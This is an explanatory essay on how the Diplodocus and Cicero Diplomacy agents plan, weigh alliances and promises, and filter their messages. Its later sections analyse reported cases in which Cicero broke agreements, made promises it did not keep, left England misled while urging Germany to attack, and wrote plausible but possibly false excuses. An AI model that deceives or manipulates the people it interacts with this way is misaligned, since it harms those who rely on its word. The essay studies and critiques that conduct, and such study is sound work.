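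There is little evidence that the two Diplodocus agents differed in loyalty. Only Expert 1 reported that Diplodocus-Low kept reassessing its alliances, and only Expert 2 reported that Diplodocus-High spared weak allies. Expert 3's complaint that Diplodocus-High was stubborn is consistent with this difference. No expert compared the two agents in the same position.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

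Expert 1's remark about reassessing alliances also accurately describes the program. The planner treats each turn as a separate game and stores neither a list of allies nor a plan for later turns.

Diplodocus's networks have no input that marks a player as an ally, so anything it retains about an alliance has to come through their other inputs. For each of 81 locations (the 75 provinces and six separate coasts), they include 38 numbers describing the current position, the same description of the previous position, and 202 numbers describing earlier orders there, in an encoding taken from Gray and colleagues. Further inputs give the season, the year, the scoring system and whether the players can talk.

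Past help can still affect the search because the anchor policy and the value function both take recent orders as input. An alliance also changes the board, since partners who trust each other move their units away from their shared border. This makes a stab more profitable.

An agent can plan afresh every turn and still stick with an ally. Diplodocus-High also planned this way, and Expert 3 found it too attached to one alliance. If cooperating with the same neighbour is clearly the best option each turn, a new search will keep finding it. Fickleness arises when two options are nearly equal.

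### An alliance that lasts one turn

In an invented example, the agent plays Austria, with armies in Budapest and Galicia, and is working with Russia against Turkey. Russia wants its army in Ukraine to take Rumania, which a Turkish army holds. In the spring, the agent can support that attack from Budapest, or it can stab Russia by moving its army from Galicia to Warsaw, a Russian centre that the army in Ukraine could still help to defend. The agent estimates its final score at 25.1% if it supports Russia and 24.9% if it stabs.

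The agent supports the attack, and the Russian army moves into Rumania. That army can no longer reach Warsaw in one move, so Warsaw is open. In the fall, the agent estimates 25.5% for continuing the alliance and 25.7% for taking Warsaw. The difference between the two estimates has shifted by only 0.4 points.

Suppose that people would stab 10% of the time in both positions, and hold the other players' policies fixed. The formula that Jacob and colleagues introduced with piKL then gives these probabilities of a stab:

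| Anchor strength λ in play | Spring | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Both Diplodocus agents play at λ = 0.0001 after the first turn. In the spring, the agent acts as a perfect ally, giving up a move to help Russia. In the fall, it attacks Russia before Russia has done anything in return. If its estimates again put peace 0.2 points ahead the following spring, it would go back to supporting Russia, which had just lost Warsaw. Expert 1 described this kind of wasted groundwork, and Goff had complained of a similar "flip/flop" in SearchBot, which also ran a new search every turn.

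The estimates are unlikely to be accurate to 0.4 points, because the value function makes errors and the search adds noise by sampling the other players' actions. The agent may therefore change sides because of an error.

A score-seeking agent is right to reconsider in the fall. It has already given its support in the spring, so it should take Warsaw if Warsaw is worth more than the alliance, even after counting all of Russia's later revenge. Any error is in the spring estimate. The value function learned from training games in which, on average, half the players had λ = 0.1 and usually stayed loyal in positions like this. It may therefore overrate an alliance that the agent itself, at λ = 0.0001, is about to break.

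A planner could avoid the reversal by subtracting, say, one point from the value of changing sides. In the example, it would then stay with Russia on both turns. But it would also be slower to leave an ally who had turned on it, which is close to the fault that Expert 3 found in Diplodocus-High.

### How training could produce patience

The two Diplodocus agents differ only in their trained networks, so a real difference in loyalty would have to come from those networks. Diplodocus-High's training games used stronger anchors, which could have changed its value function's estimate of what an alliance is worth.

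Take another invented position, in which the agent can stab now for an expected score of 26%. If it waits and its ally stays loyal, it will score 30%, but if the ally stabs first, it will score 18%. With a probability $p$ that the ally stabs, waiting is worth

$$30(1-p) + 18p = 30 - 12p$$

percent, which is better than stabbing as long as $p$ is below one third.

In the earlier example, where stabbing gains two points and humans stab 10% of the time, players would stab 56% of the time in Diplodocus-Low's training games and 29% of the time in Diplodocus-High's. A value function learned from those games would value waiting at 23.3% for Diplodocus-Low and 26.5% for Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-Low would therefore stab at once and Diplodocus-High would wait, although the penalty for departing from human play is negligible for both. Diplodocus-High would wait only because it expects less treachery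 from its ally, even if an observer would see this as patience.

This could explain why Diplodocus-High left weak allies alone, but the opposite effect is also possible, because players who rarely stab may be less prepared for a stab and so more profitable to attack. If Diplodocus-High's value function valued an immediate stab at 28% for this reason, it would stab too. The example shows that a stronger anchor in training can make an agent more patient, and the experts' comments suggest that it may have done so. Chance differences between training runs could also be responsible, because Bakhtin and colleagues tested only one agent of each kind against people.

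The search method may explain this stubbornness. The planner gives every player the same mixture of types each turn, regardless of what that player has just done. If the anchor policy and the value function give too little weight to a recent attack, the planner will keep favoring the same player as a partner because of its position on the map. However, both agents share this feature, so it does not explain why Expert 3 noticed the problem only in Diplodocus-High.

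Counting stabs would help decide between these explanations, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often either agent stabbed, and no published count by anchor strength appears to exist. Trigfea63 noted in 2022 that the tournament games were available on webDiplomacy. A researcher could find every case in which a neighbour supported one of the agents, count how often the agent attacked that neighbour within the next two turns, and compare that rate with the human players' rate in the same games. A further experiment would be needed to settle the role of the training anchor, using both value functions to evaluate the same positions under fixed search settings.

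## 2022: Cicero's planner and how promises entered it

Diplodocus judged whether a neighbour would cooperate from only the board and recent orders. Cicero, which Meta AI announced in November 2022, played full-press Diplomacy in English, so it could also ask. Its planner therefore had to account for what other players promised and what Cicero had promised them. It did this mainly by giving its anchor policy the conversation as input (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

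During a turn, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. The anchor policy reads the board, earlier orders and Cicero's conversations, and gives a probability for each action that each player might take.
2. For each of the other six players, the planner runs a separate DiL-piKL search between Cicero and that player. The result is a forecast of the player's orders.
3. The planner combines the six forecasts and adjusts them for deals that the other players may have made among themselves.
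4. It chooses Cicero's own orders.
5. A language model writes messages that fit those orders, and several filters discard unsuitable ones.
6. When Cicero sends or receives a message, the planner starts again. At the end of the turn, Cicero submits its latest plan.

Three days after the announcement, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out that engineers had designed most of this structure by hand, while many recent AI systems consist of one large network. Because the parts are separate, one can trace where a promise affects Cicero's behaviour and where it does not.

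### An anchor that reads the conversation

The researchers built the anchor from BART-large, a general language model. They trained it first to write Diplomacy messages and then to predict orders. Their data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in all.

The network predicts the orders of all seven players from the messages one player has sent and received, the position, earlier orders and that player's rating. It always uses one player's point of view because players cannot read messages between others. The input holds at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so long message histories lose their oldest messages.

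A promise changes the anchor's predictions for both sides. If England tells France that it will leave the English Channel, the anchor considers England more likely to leave. If France has promised to withdraw a fleet in return, the anchor also considers that withdrawal more likely, because people who write such messages usually act on them. The size of each change depends on how often people kept similar promises. Bakhtin and colleagues removed suspected lies from the training data of another network, but they do not report doing so for the anchor. It presumably also learned how people break their word.

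For each player, the planner draws 30 actions from the anchor and 30 from a second policy, which the researchers trained by self-play and which does not take messages as input. It then keeps the 35 actions that are most likely under the anchor. The second policy can contribute strong moves that people seldom make, but the planner may discard such a move if the conversation makes it very unlikely under the anchor.

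### One conversation at a time

Diplodocus searched over all seven players at once, which fails when players talk in private. If Cicero, as Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, this search would let France respond to a message it never saw.

Cicero's planner runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL with each other player in turn. In every round, Cicero and that player draw actions from their current policies. The self-play policy fills in orders for the remaining five players, and the value function scores the resulting position.

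DiL-piKL models each player as a mixture of types with different anchor strengths. Cicero uses six strengths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale: roughly 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The planner multiplies these strengths by 10 on the first turn to reproduce the variety of human openings. On every turn, it also scales them up in volatile positions and down in quiet ones, because the researchers had noticed informally that people seem to care less about a given difference in score when the outcome is very uncertain.

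An invented example shows how a promise and a temptation combine. Suppose that people in some kind of position stab 10% of the time if nobody has said anything relevant, 2% of the time after promising not to, and 60% of the time after an openly hostile message. With the six unscaled anchor strengths and everyone else's play held fixed, the planner would expect a stab with these probabilities:

| What the partner would gain by stabbing | After a promise | Nothing said | After a hostile message |
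|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 0.8% | 4% | 29% |
| 2 points | 36% | 47% | 82% |
| 20 points | 69% | 77% | 94% |

An imitation policy on its own would forecast a 2% chance of attack after a promise in all three rows. The planner's forecast depends partly on the promise, but more on the partner's incentives. It rates an attack as more likely from a player who has just promised peace but could gain 20 points by attacking than from one who has sent threats but would lose by carrying them out.

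### Deals that Cicero cannot see

The six searches produce six independent forecasts, although the other players are also making plans together. Suppose Germany has agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero does not know which. It forecasts a 70% chance that Germany will support a move to the Ruhr and a 60% chance that France will move there, with Munich as the alternative in both cases. If the two choices were independent, the orders would match only 54% of the time.

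To correct this, the planner draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions from the separate forecasts and gives each combination $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}.$$

The numerator is the probability the self-play policy gives to the whole combination. The denominator is the product of the probabilities it gives to each player's action separately. If the policy gives each of the two matching pairs a probability of 45% and each of the two mismatched pairs 5%, a matching pair gets a weight of 1.8 and a mismatched pair 0.2. After the adjustment, the orders match 91% of the time. Cicero then prepares for a supported French attack, even though it has not seen the agreement behind it.

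### What Cicero's own promise is worth

With this forecast $\pi_{-i}$ of what the others will do, Cicero plays the action that maximizes

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score and $\tau_i$ is the anchor's probability for the action, given the conversation. piKL assigns a probability to each action and samples one according to those probabilities. Cicero's formula instead selects a single action, which gives the language model one plan to write about.

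The second term can keep Cicero from breaking an agreement. As with piKL, Cicero favors breaking one only if the gain exceeds λ times the natural logarithm of the anchor's odds on keeping it.

| What the anchor expects of Cicero | Gain needed before Cicero attacks |
|---|---|
| Peace 90%, attack 10% | 0.7 points |
| Peace 98%, attack 2% | 1.2 points |
| Peace 99.9%, attack 0.1% | 2.1 points |

If a promise moved the anchor from the first row to the second, the penalty for attacking would rise by half a point of expected score. This obstacle is real but small, since capturing a single centre can easily be worth more.

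The anchor strength Cicero uses for its own moves is about equal to the second-lowest of the six it uses to forecast other players' moves, and well below the four highest. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the low value for the same reason as in Diplodocus, so that the agent could avoid human mistakes while still predicting them in others. In a game where players negotiate, the low value also leaves Cicero freer to depart from its agreements.

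### England's three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. Cicero proposes peace so that England can attack Russia and France can attack Italy. The researchers then gave Cicero three different replies.

In the first case, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. The planner now assigns an 85% probability to England withdrawing to the North Sea. Cicero pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

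In the second case, England answers that France has been fighting it all game and that it cannot trust France not to stab. The planner puts the probability of an English attack at about 90%. Cicero keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third case, England agrees on the condition that France also move its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. Cicero moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic but leaves the armies where they are, because giving up Kiel and Holland would make it too vulnerable.

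The planner does not label the third reply as a trick. England's proposal presumably makes the two army moves more likely under the anchor, but that can add only a little to their value. At λ = 0.003, an action that is 100 times as likely as another under the anchor gains 1.4 points, and exposing two centres would probably lower Cicero's expected score by more than that. The paper does not give the estimated scores for this position. The researchers also selected it to show the method at work, so it is weak evidence of how often Cicero responds so sensibly.

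### Lies without a lie detector

An agent that only imitates people is easy to fool. In another example from the paper, England's opening leads naturally to a convoy to Norway, and an imitation policy gives that convoy a probability of about 94%. Russia would much prefer the English army to go to Belgium, so it sends a message thanking England for agreeing to that, although England never agreed. The imitation policy then gives the move to Belgium a probability of 85%.

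Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the network confuses cause and effect. In human games, people normally thank each other for an agreement only if one exists, so the thanks predict the move without causing it. Meta's announcement *CICERO* (2022) gives a similar case in which a player says they are glad the agent agreed to leave Paris, and the agent then leaves.

A false message changes the anchor in Cicero's planner, which does not separately judge whether messages are true. The search then checks which actions would benefit each player. When Cicero plays England, it moves to Norway if that is clearly better for England, whatever Russia has written. If a neighbour promises peace but would gain a lot by attacking, the score-seeking types in the forecast still attack.

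According to the paper, planning eliminates this weakness, but that claim is a little too strong. If all of the remaining 15% went to Norway, the false thanks would still give Belgium a half-point advantage in Cicero's own choice, and the advantage would be larger if Norway's share were smaller. A lie can therefore determine which of two nearly equal moves Cicero chooses. The method also works less well when the value function rates a liar's attack as unprofitable, because the planner then has no basis for predicting it.

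### Writing from a plan

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the webDiplomacy conversations, writes Cicero's messages. Its input includes the board, the earlier messages, and an intent, which is a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Training the model to relate messages to plans required an intent for every message in the training data, but the human players had not recorded any.

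The orders that people later submitted were unsuitable as labels for their messages, because people lied or changed their plans. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked, labeling the message with the attack would teach the model to promise support whenever it planned an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted each label to match what the message said, so they trained another network to infer the labels.

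This network predicts the orders that a conversation points to. The researchers let it read only as far as the message in question, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. They also added an invented ending in which both players say they have entered the orders, which makes the network treat the proposal as settled. Finally, they removed likely lies from its training data. They gave each turn a lie score,

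$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the turn's conversation, $s_{t+1}$ is the start of the next turn and $M$ is a list of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". The score is high if a dialogue model considers it likely that some player $i$ would now accuse some player $j$. Marcus and Davis describe the method as a search for later complaints, but it needs only the probability of a complaint, so it can also catch lies that the victim let pass. The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

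Cicero's developers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had marked by hand. A basic version of the network included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model that already knew Diplomacy conversation raised this to 87%. Adding the invented ending raised it to 93%, and removing likely lies raised it to 97%.

Most false messages thus stayed in the language model's training data, but with labels that made them true. A false promise of support became an example of how to promise support when a player plans to give it.

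### What goes into an intent

During play, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of an action for Cicero and an action for the other player. Cicero's action is the one it would submit if the turn ended at that moment. For the other player, the planner considers only actions that the player might plausibly take and that people might plausibly discuss. An action qualifies if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action, according to both the planner's forecast and a network that imitates the intents of human messages. From these, the planner picks the action with the highest expected score for Cicero. Cicero's proposals are therefore self-interested, but they stay within what the other player might accept.

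Intents also cover the period up to the next turn on which units move, but the planner does not choose these later orders. A network fills them in by imitating people, given the plan for the current turn, because the researchers wanted to save time and thought the future too uncertain to be worth optimizing. When Cicero promises to support an ally next spring, it has not used search to check whether that will be in its interest. The promise resembles what a person would say, and the planner will choose Cicero's orders afresh next spring.

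Even Cicero's plan for the current turn can change with the next message. If France agrees to a joint attack and Germany then makes a better offer, the planner may change Cicero's orders, and Cicero plays whichever plan came last. Nothing in the procedure requires it to tell France. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take" but reports him adding that it sometimes changes its mind. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes that this made Cicero honest.

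Time pressure weakened the link between Cicero's messages and its plans a little further. Negotiation periods lasted five minutes, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. A separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and another kept the orders up to date. If every incoming message had interrupted every machine, Cicero might never have finished writing, so each conversation machine restarted only when the player it was talking to sent a message. Cicero could therefore send France a message based on a plan that did not yet reflect what Germany had just said.

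Conditioning on intents made the messages fit the plans better. Two experts rated unfiltered messages for 126 positions. They judged 93% of the intent-conditioned model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but no intent and 76% for one that saw only the conversation.

A message can fit the plan and still leave out what matters most to the recipient. In an example from the paper, Cicero plays England and plans to convoy an army to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem.

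Another network decides whether Cicero should write to a player, based on the board and the conversation but not the plan. The researchers added a rule that makes Cicero try to contact a player if its first plan of the turn involves support, a convoy or a shared target with that player. They added no such rule for players it plans to attack.

### Two filters that affect honesty

The language model sometimes generated messages that contradicted its intent or revealed too much of it. Bakhtin and colleagues used one filter for each problem, and a group of 16 classifiers that removed nonsense and blocked about half of all generated messages.

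The first filter calculates how probable Cicero's planned action looks to a reader of the conversation, with and without the new message. If the message lowers that probability by more than 0.005, Cicero does not send it. A denial of a planned attack should fail this test, since it makes the attack look less likely.

The researchers chose the threshold using 1,013 messages, of which experts had marked 20 as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) and also blocked 24% of the other messages. In this sample, it would have reduced contradictions from 2.0% of messages to about 0.9%. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a threshold usually does somewhat better on the messages used to choose it. During the league games, the filter blocked 19% of generated messages. It checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so it does not check promises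 about next year.

The second filter is meant to stop Cicero from revealing too much, since a player who announces an attack gives the victim time to defend. The language model writes eight candidate messages. For each one, the planner forecasts the recipient's orders again and works out how well Cicero's planned action would do against them. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.7 points of expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, the filter removes the worst three and picks one of the others at random. The researchers set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 positions, experts who had a preference between an accepted and a rejected message chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

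Together, the filters make Cicero more discreet. When it plans an attack, the first filter tends to block messages that deny the attack, and the second tends to block messages that admit it, so messages about something else are the most likely to get through. Because the second filter ranks messages only by their effect on Cicero's score, it does not remove a message for being misleading. If a misleading message gets past the first filter, the second may rank it above a frank one.

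### A value function that never sees a message

Like Diplodocus's networks, the value function receives positions, recent orders and the game's settings, but no messages. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it by self-play, and simulating conversations in all those games would have taken a huge amount of computation.

They still wanted its estimates to reflect the fact that players coordinate in private. Their solution was an anchor for the orders of all seven players together. If people often support an ally's attack in some position, the records show the two orders occurring together, even though the conversation that produced them is missing. In self-play, the target policy for a combination of actions $a$ is

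$$p(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp\!\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.03,$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the joint anchor's probability for the whole combination and $Q_i(a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected score from its own action. With separate anchors for each player, the formula would reduce to ordinary piKL.

This training helped in games with coordinated opponents. Against six agents that shared a joint policy, an agent with Cicero's value function scored 55%, while one that used the training method behind Diplodocus scored 47%. When the other agents acted independently, as the Diplodocus method assumed in training, Cicero's method scored 22% and the Diplodocus method scored 26%.

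The missing messages matter most when Cicero considers breaking an agreement. Suppose Cicero is playing France and can take a centre from England. The value function gives the resulting position the same score whether Cicero had promised England peace or declared war. The function can learn that victims of an attack tend to fight back, because the orders include the attack, but it cannot learn that they fight back harder after a broken promise. On the next turn, the anchor can use England's angry message to predict hostile moves, but by then Cicero has already attacked.

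A promise therefore directly affects the anchor but not the value function. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over a whole game.

### Forty games with people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Games ended after the game year 1908. The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing an agent until the study was over.

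Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%. An even split would give each player 14.3%, so Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share.

Cicero ranked tenth among the 83 participants. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and the other three had played two, four and 11. The player with 11 games averaged 35%, which suggests that the strongest human in the league was better than Cicero. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, Cicero came second. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

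These scores do not measure how much the conversations contributed, since a good planner could have done well while saying little of use. To investigate this, the researchers ran 280 simulated games for each pairing they tested. Each game placed one agent among six copies of either Cicero or an imitation agent, which talks and chooses its orders by copying people.

| Single agent | Among six imitation agents | Among six Ciceros |
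|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% | – |

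Most of these scores have a margin of error of one to two points. Among imitation agents, an agent that sent no messages scored very badly, while one that sent extra messages scored above 50%. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people in the data wrote many friendly messages to players they were cooperating with, so the imitation agents responded to the number of messages with friendly orders. The content of the messages hardly mattered. Among six Ciceros, sending four times as many messages made no clear difference to the score.

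In the second row, removing the intents and filters, which were most of what kept Cicero's messages close to its plans, did not lower its score. This does not settle whether honesty helped Cicero with people, because opponents who respond mainly to the quantity of messages cannot reward honesty or punish a lie.

Replacing the value function with one trained only on human games had a clearer effect, lowering Cicero's performance by about six points against both kinds of opponent. Much of Cicero's strength thus came from a component that did not take the conversation as input.

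Conversation also helped in games among copies of Cicero, where an agent that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% instead of 14.3%. The content of Cicero's messages may have mattered less. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three players could send messages and four could not. Messages about moves gained the senders only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

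### Support orders with and without talk

Bakhtin and colleagues also counted cross-player supports in the league games, which gives more direct evidence of cooperation than the scores do. They compared the orders Cicero submitted with those it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message, and with those Diplodocus-High would have chosen in the same positions. As in the DipNet counts, an effective support is one that changed the result. The last column counts supports for another player's move, given or received, where that player made the move.

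| Orders, average per game | Cross-player supports | Effective supports | Supports for another player's move | Supports that matched the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Cicero at the start of the turn | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

Cicero gave about as many supports as the human players, but about a quarter fewer of them matched the other player's move. The support orders it gave after negotiation matched 25% more often than those it had planned beforehand, and 65% more often than those of Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-High would have given the most supports and had the fewest matches. That fits an agent that can't exchange messages, since it has to guess its partner's move and sometimes uses supports as signals.

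The comparison favours Cicero's final orders because the other players had negotiated with Cicero and chosen their moves accordingly, while the two alternative sets of orders were never played. If Diplodocus-High had been playing, its neighbours would have seen its earlier supports and might have adapted to them. The gap between Cicero and the human players is easier to interpret because both sets of orders come from real play. Even with a planner that processed every message it received, Cicero's conversations led to joint moves less often than conversations between people did.

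## 2022 to 2024: Why Cicero broke agreements and whether that was deception

Cicero kept some agreements and broke others, sometimes soon after making them. Its developers said that it changed its mind but did not lie. Critics who read its games called it a liar. Part of this dispute is factual, because Cicero had an explicit plan whenever it wrote a message, and the two can be compared. The rest is about which kinds of broken agreement count as deception.

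### What the designers claimed

In their paper on Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they achieved human-level play while controlling the agent's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but they also say that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Team members made stronger statements in public. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mike Lewis described Cicero as "designed to never intentionally backstab", though he added that it sometimes changed its mind. When the team took questions on Reddit on 8 December 2022, one member, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff added that it only "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. He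 had been able to see the agent's plans alongside its messages, which people reading a transcript cannot do.

Nobody on the team claimed that Cicero kept its agreements. But many readers would have taken "never intentionally backstab" to mean that, because Diplomacy players call an attack on a partner a backstab, whatever the attacker was planning when they last messaged that partner.

Goff, one of the developers, also said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, which he called one of the project's most interesting findings. He said its results improved even when it told players it was attacking them. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* reports that early versions were outright deceptive and that the researchers added filters to make the agent lie less.

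Adam Lerer, another developer, gave a narrower reason for abandoning deception. As quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, he said that Cicero was poor at judging how much a particular lie would hurt later cooperation. This fits Goff's account. An agent that can't judge that harm may do best by never lying, even if a more skilful liar would do better, so the finding doesn't show that lying is a bad strategy in Diplomacy.

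It is also hard to check, because the paper does not compare an honest version of Cicero with a lying one in games against people. In the nearest test, Cicero scored no worse without its intents and filters, but its opponents were simulated and could not punish a lie.

Lerer's argument applies to broken promises as well as lies, because an agent that can't estimate how a lie will hurt it later can't estimate how a broken promise will either. The designers dealt with this weakness in Cicero's messages by tying them to its plans, but they let it choose its orders with almost no regard for its earlier messages.

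### Four ways for a promise to fail

Cicero's design allowed a promise to fail in four ways, and one broken agreement can involve several of them.

| Type of failure | What happens | Why Cicero's design allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plan | The message matches the plan, and then the plan changes | The planner starts again after every message, and Cicero need not announce the change |
| Mismatch | The message contradicts the plan from the start | The filter for contradictions misses about a third of them |
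| Unplanned future | The promise concerns a later turn | A network that imitates people fills in later orders, without any search |
| Silence | Cicero does not mention an attack | Another filter tends to remove messages that would help the victim defend |

Mismatches were probably uncommon but not negligible. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. In the sample they used to set the filter, about 0.9% of the messages that passed it contradicted the plan. At that rate, Cicero would have sent about 50 such messages, or slightly more than one per game. In a separate review, experts judged that 7% of unfiltered messages did not fit the plan. If the filter worked equally well on those, the total would be about 175, or four per game. Both samples are small, and many of these messages would have been slips about a single unit. Still, a mismatch could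 realistically explain any one false promise.

### The North Sea

Park and colleagues searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and reported several cases of deception. Their main example comes from Game 438141, in which Cicero played France. A summary of the paper on the site of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also by Park and colleagues, describes the exchange message by message:

1. Cicero proposes to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England holds.
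2. Germany agrees to invade.
3. Cicero offers England an alliance and promises to support the North Sea.
4. England accepts.
5. Cicero tells Germany to move in, because "England thinks I'm supporting him".

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it allied with England. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the designers' claims about Cicero's honesty are false.

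The order of the messages does not quite prove premeditation. Cicero made a new plan after each message, so it could have switched to supporting England after talking to Germany, and switched back after England accepted. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the case, grants that this reading is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. The reading is also unlikely, because Cicero would have had to change its plan twice, each time just before writing to the player who would welcome the new one.

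A message can also conflict with Cicero's plan without the plan ever changing. Cicero may never have planned to support England, and the language model may have promised the support anyway. The filter should have blocked such a message, but it had a weakness besides its one-in-three miss rate. It rejected a message only if the message lowered the probability that a reader of the conversation would give Cicero's planned orders by more than 0.5 percentage points. If that probability was already below 0.5%, no message could lower it enough to be rejected. This may have happened often for powers with many units, because they have so many possible sets of orders.

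The design of the intents made such a promise more likely. The intent behind the message to England covered only Cicero's and England's orders, not Germany's invasion. Bakhtin and colleagues had considered including other players' actions, but found that richer intents were harder to label and choose. If Cicero's own orders were harmless to England that turn, a friendly message would have fitted the intent well, even though Cicero had just encouraged Germany to invade.

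The language model had access to the plan to attack England because its input included Cicero's conversations with all the other players. It had learned from human players, who often send a reassuring message to someone they have just arranged to attack. The model could have reproduced this pattern without any part of Cicero planning to deceive England. This explanation is an inference from the design, but it accounts for the order of the messages without assuming that Cicero happened to change its plans twice.

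The last message is the most damaging to the designers' account because in it Cicero gives Germany England's mistaken belief as a reason to attack. None of the published messages corrects that belief. Whatever Cicero planned when it made the promise, it left England misled and encouraged Germany to take advantage.

The transcript does not show whether the promise was sincere, because Park and colleagues quote Cicero's messages but not the plans behind them. If Cicero's plan when it wrote to England included an order to support the North Sea, the promise was sincere and the plan later changed; if not, the message was false when Cicero sent it.

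They also write that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The result alone doesn't show how much the deception contributed, since Cicero was also a strong tactical player.

### The demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia

Park and colleagues report that in the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both players keep their units out of. Soon after, it proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues classify this as betrayal but do not claim that the agreement was false from the start.

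A changed plan explains this case well, because the agreement came before the proposal to Germany. People expect a demilitarized zone to last for several turns, so England may have understood the message as a lasting commitment. Cicero had searched for good orders only for the current turn, and its plan beyond that was a guess about the next one.

*We need to talk about Cicero* cites a commenter who suggests that Cicero's promise to keep Galicia demilitarized may only have been the phrase that winning players tend to use in that position. This underestimates the role of Cicero's intents, which tied most messages to actual orders. The promise probably meant that Cicero's units would stay out of the area that turn, but it meant little for later turns.

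In the third case, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. Cicero attacked Russia, and the Russian player asked why. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

The reply describes a possible reason for the planner's choice. If the planner assigned a high probability to Russia attacking despite the agreement, striking first may have had the best expected score. Cicero would then have either changed its plan or made a promise about future moves it had not yet planned.

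But the reply is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked. The language model received the planned orders, not the estimates that had led to them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the intents gave Cicero little control over explanations of its actions. The model's training data included many apologies and excuses by people who had just attacked a partner, and it could write a plausible one whether or not it was true.

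*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a similar problem in another game. Cicero, as Turkey, announced that it would move a fleet to the Black Sea to support a human player's attack on Rumania. It was already supporting that attack from Bulgaria, so the reason made no sense. The author suspects that Cicero wanted the fleet there to threaten the same player, but the game ended before any attack. Checking Cicero's messages against its orders could not catch a false reason like this, because Cicero made the move it announced.

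### The price of a promise

Cicero's own promises did little to restrain it. At λ = 0.003, the anchor strength it used for its own orders, a promise that raises the anchor's probability of peace from 90% to 98% raises the gain needed for a stab from 0.66 to 1.17 points. If the estimated scores stay the same, the promise changes Cicero's choice only when the gain from a stab lies between those two figures.

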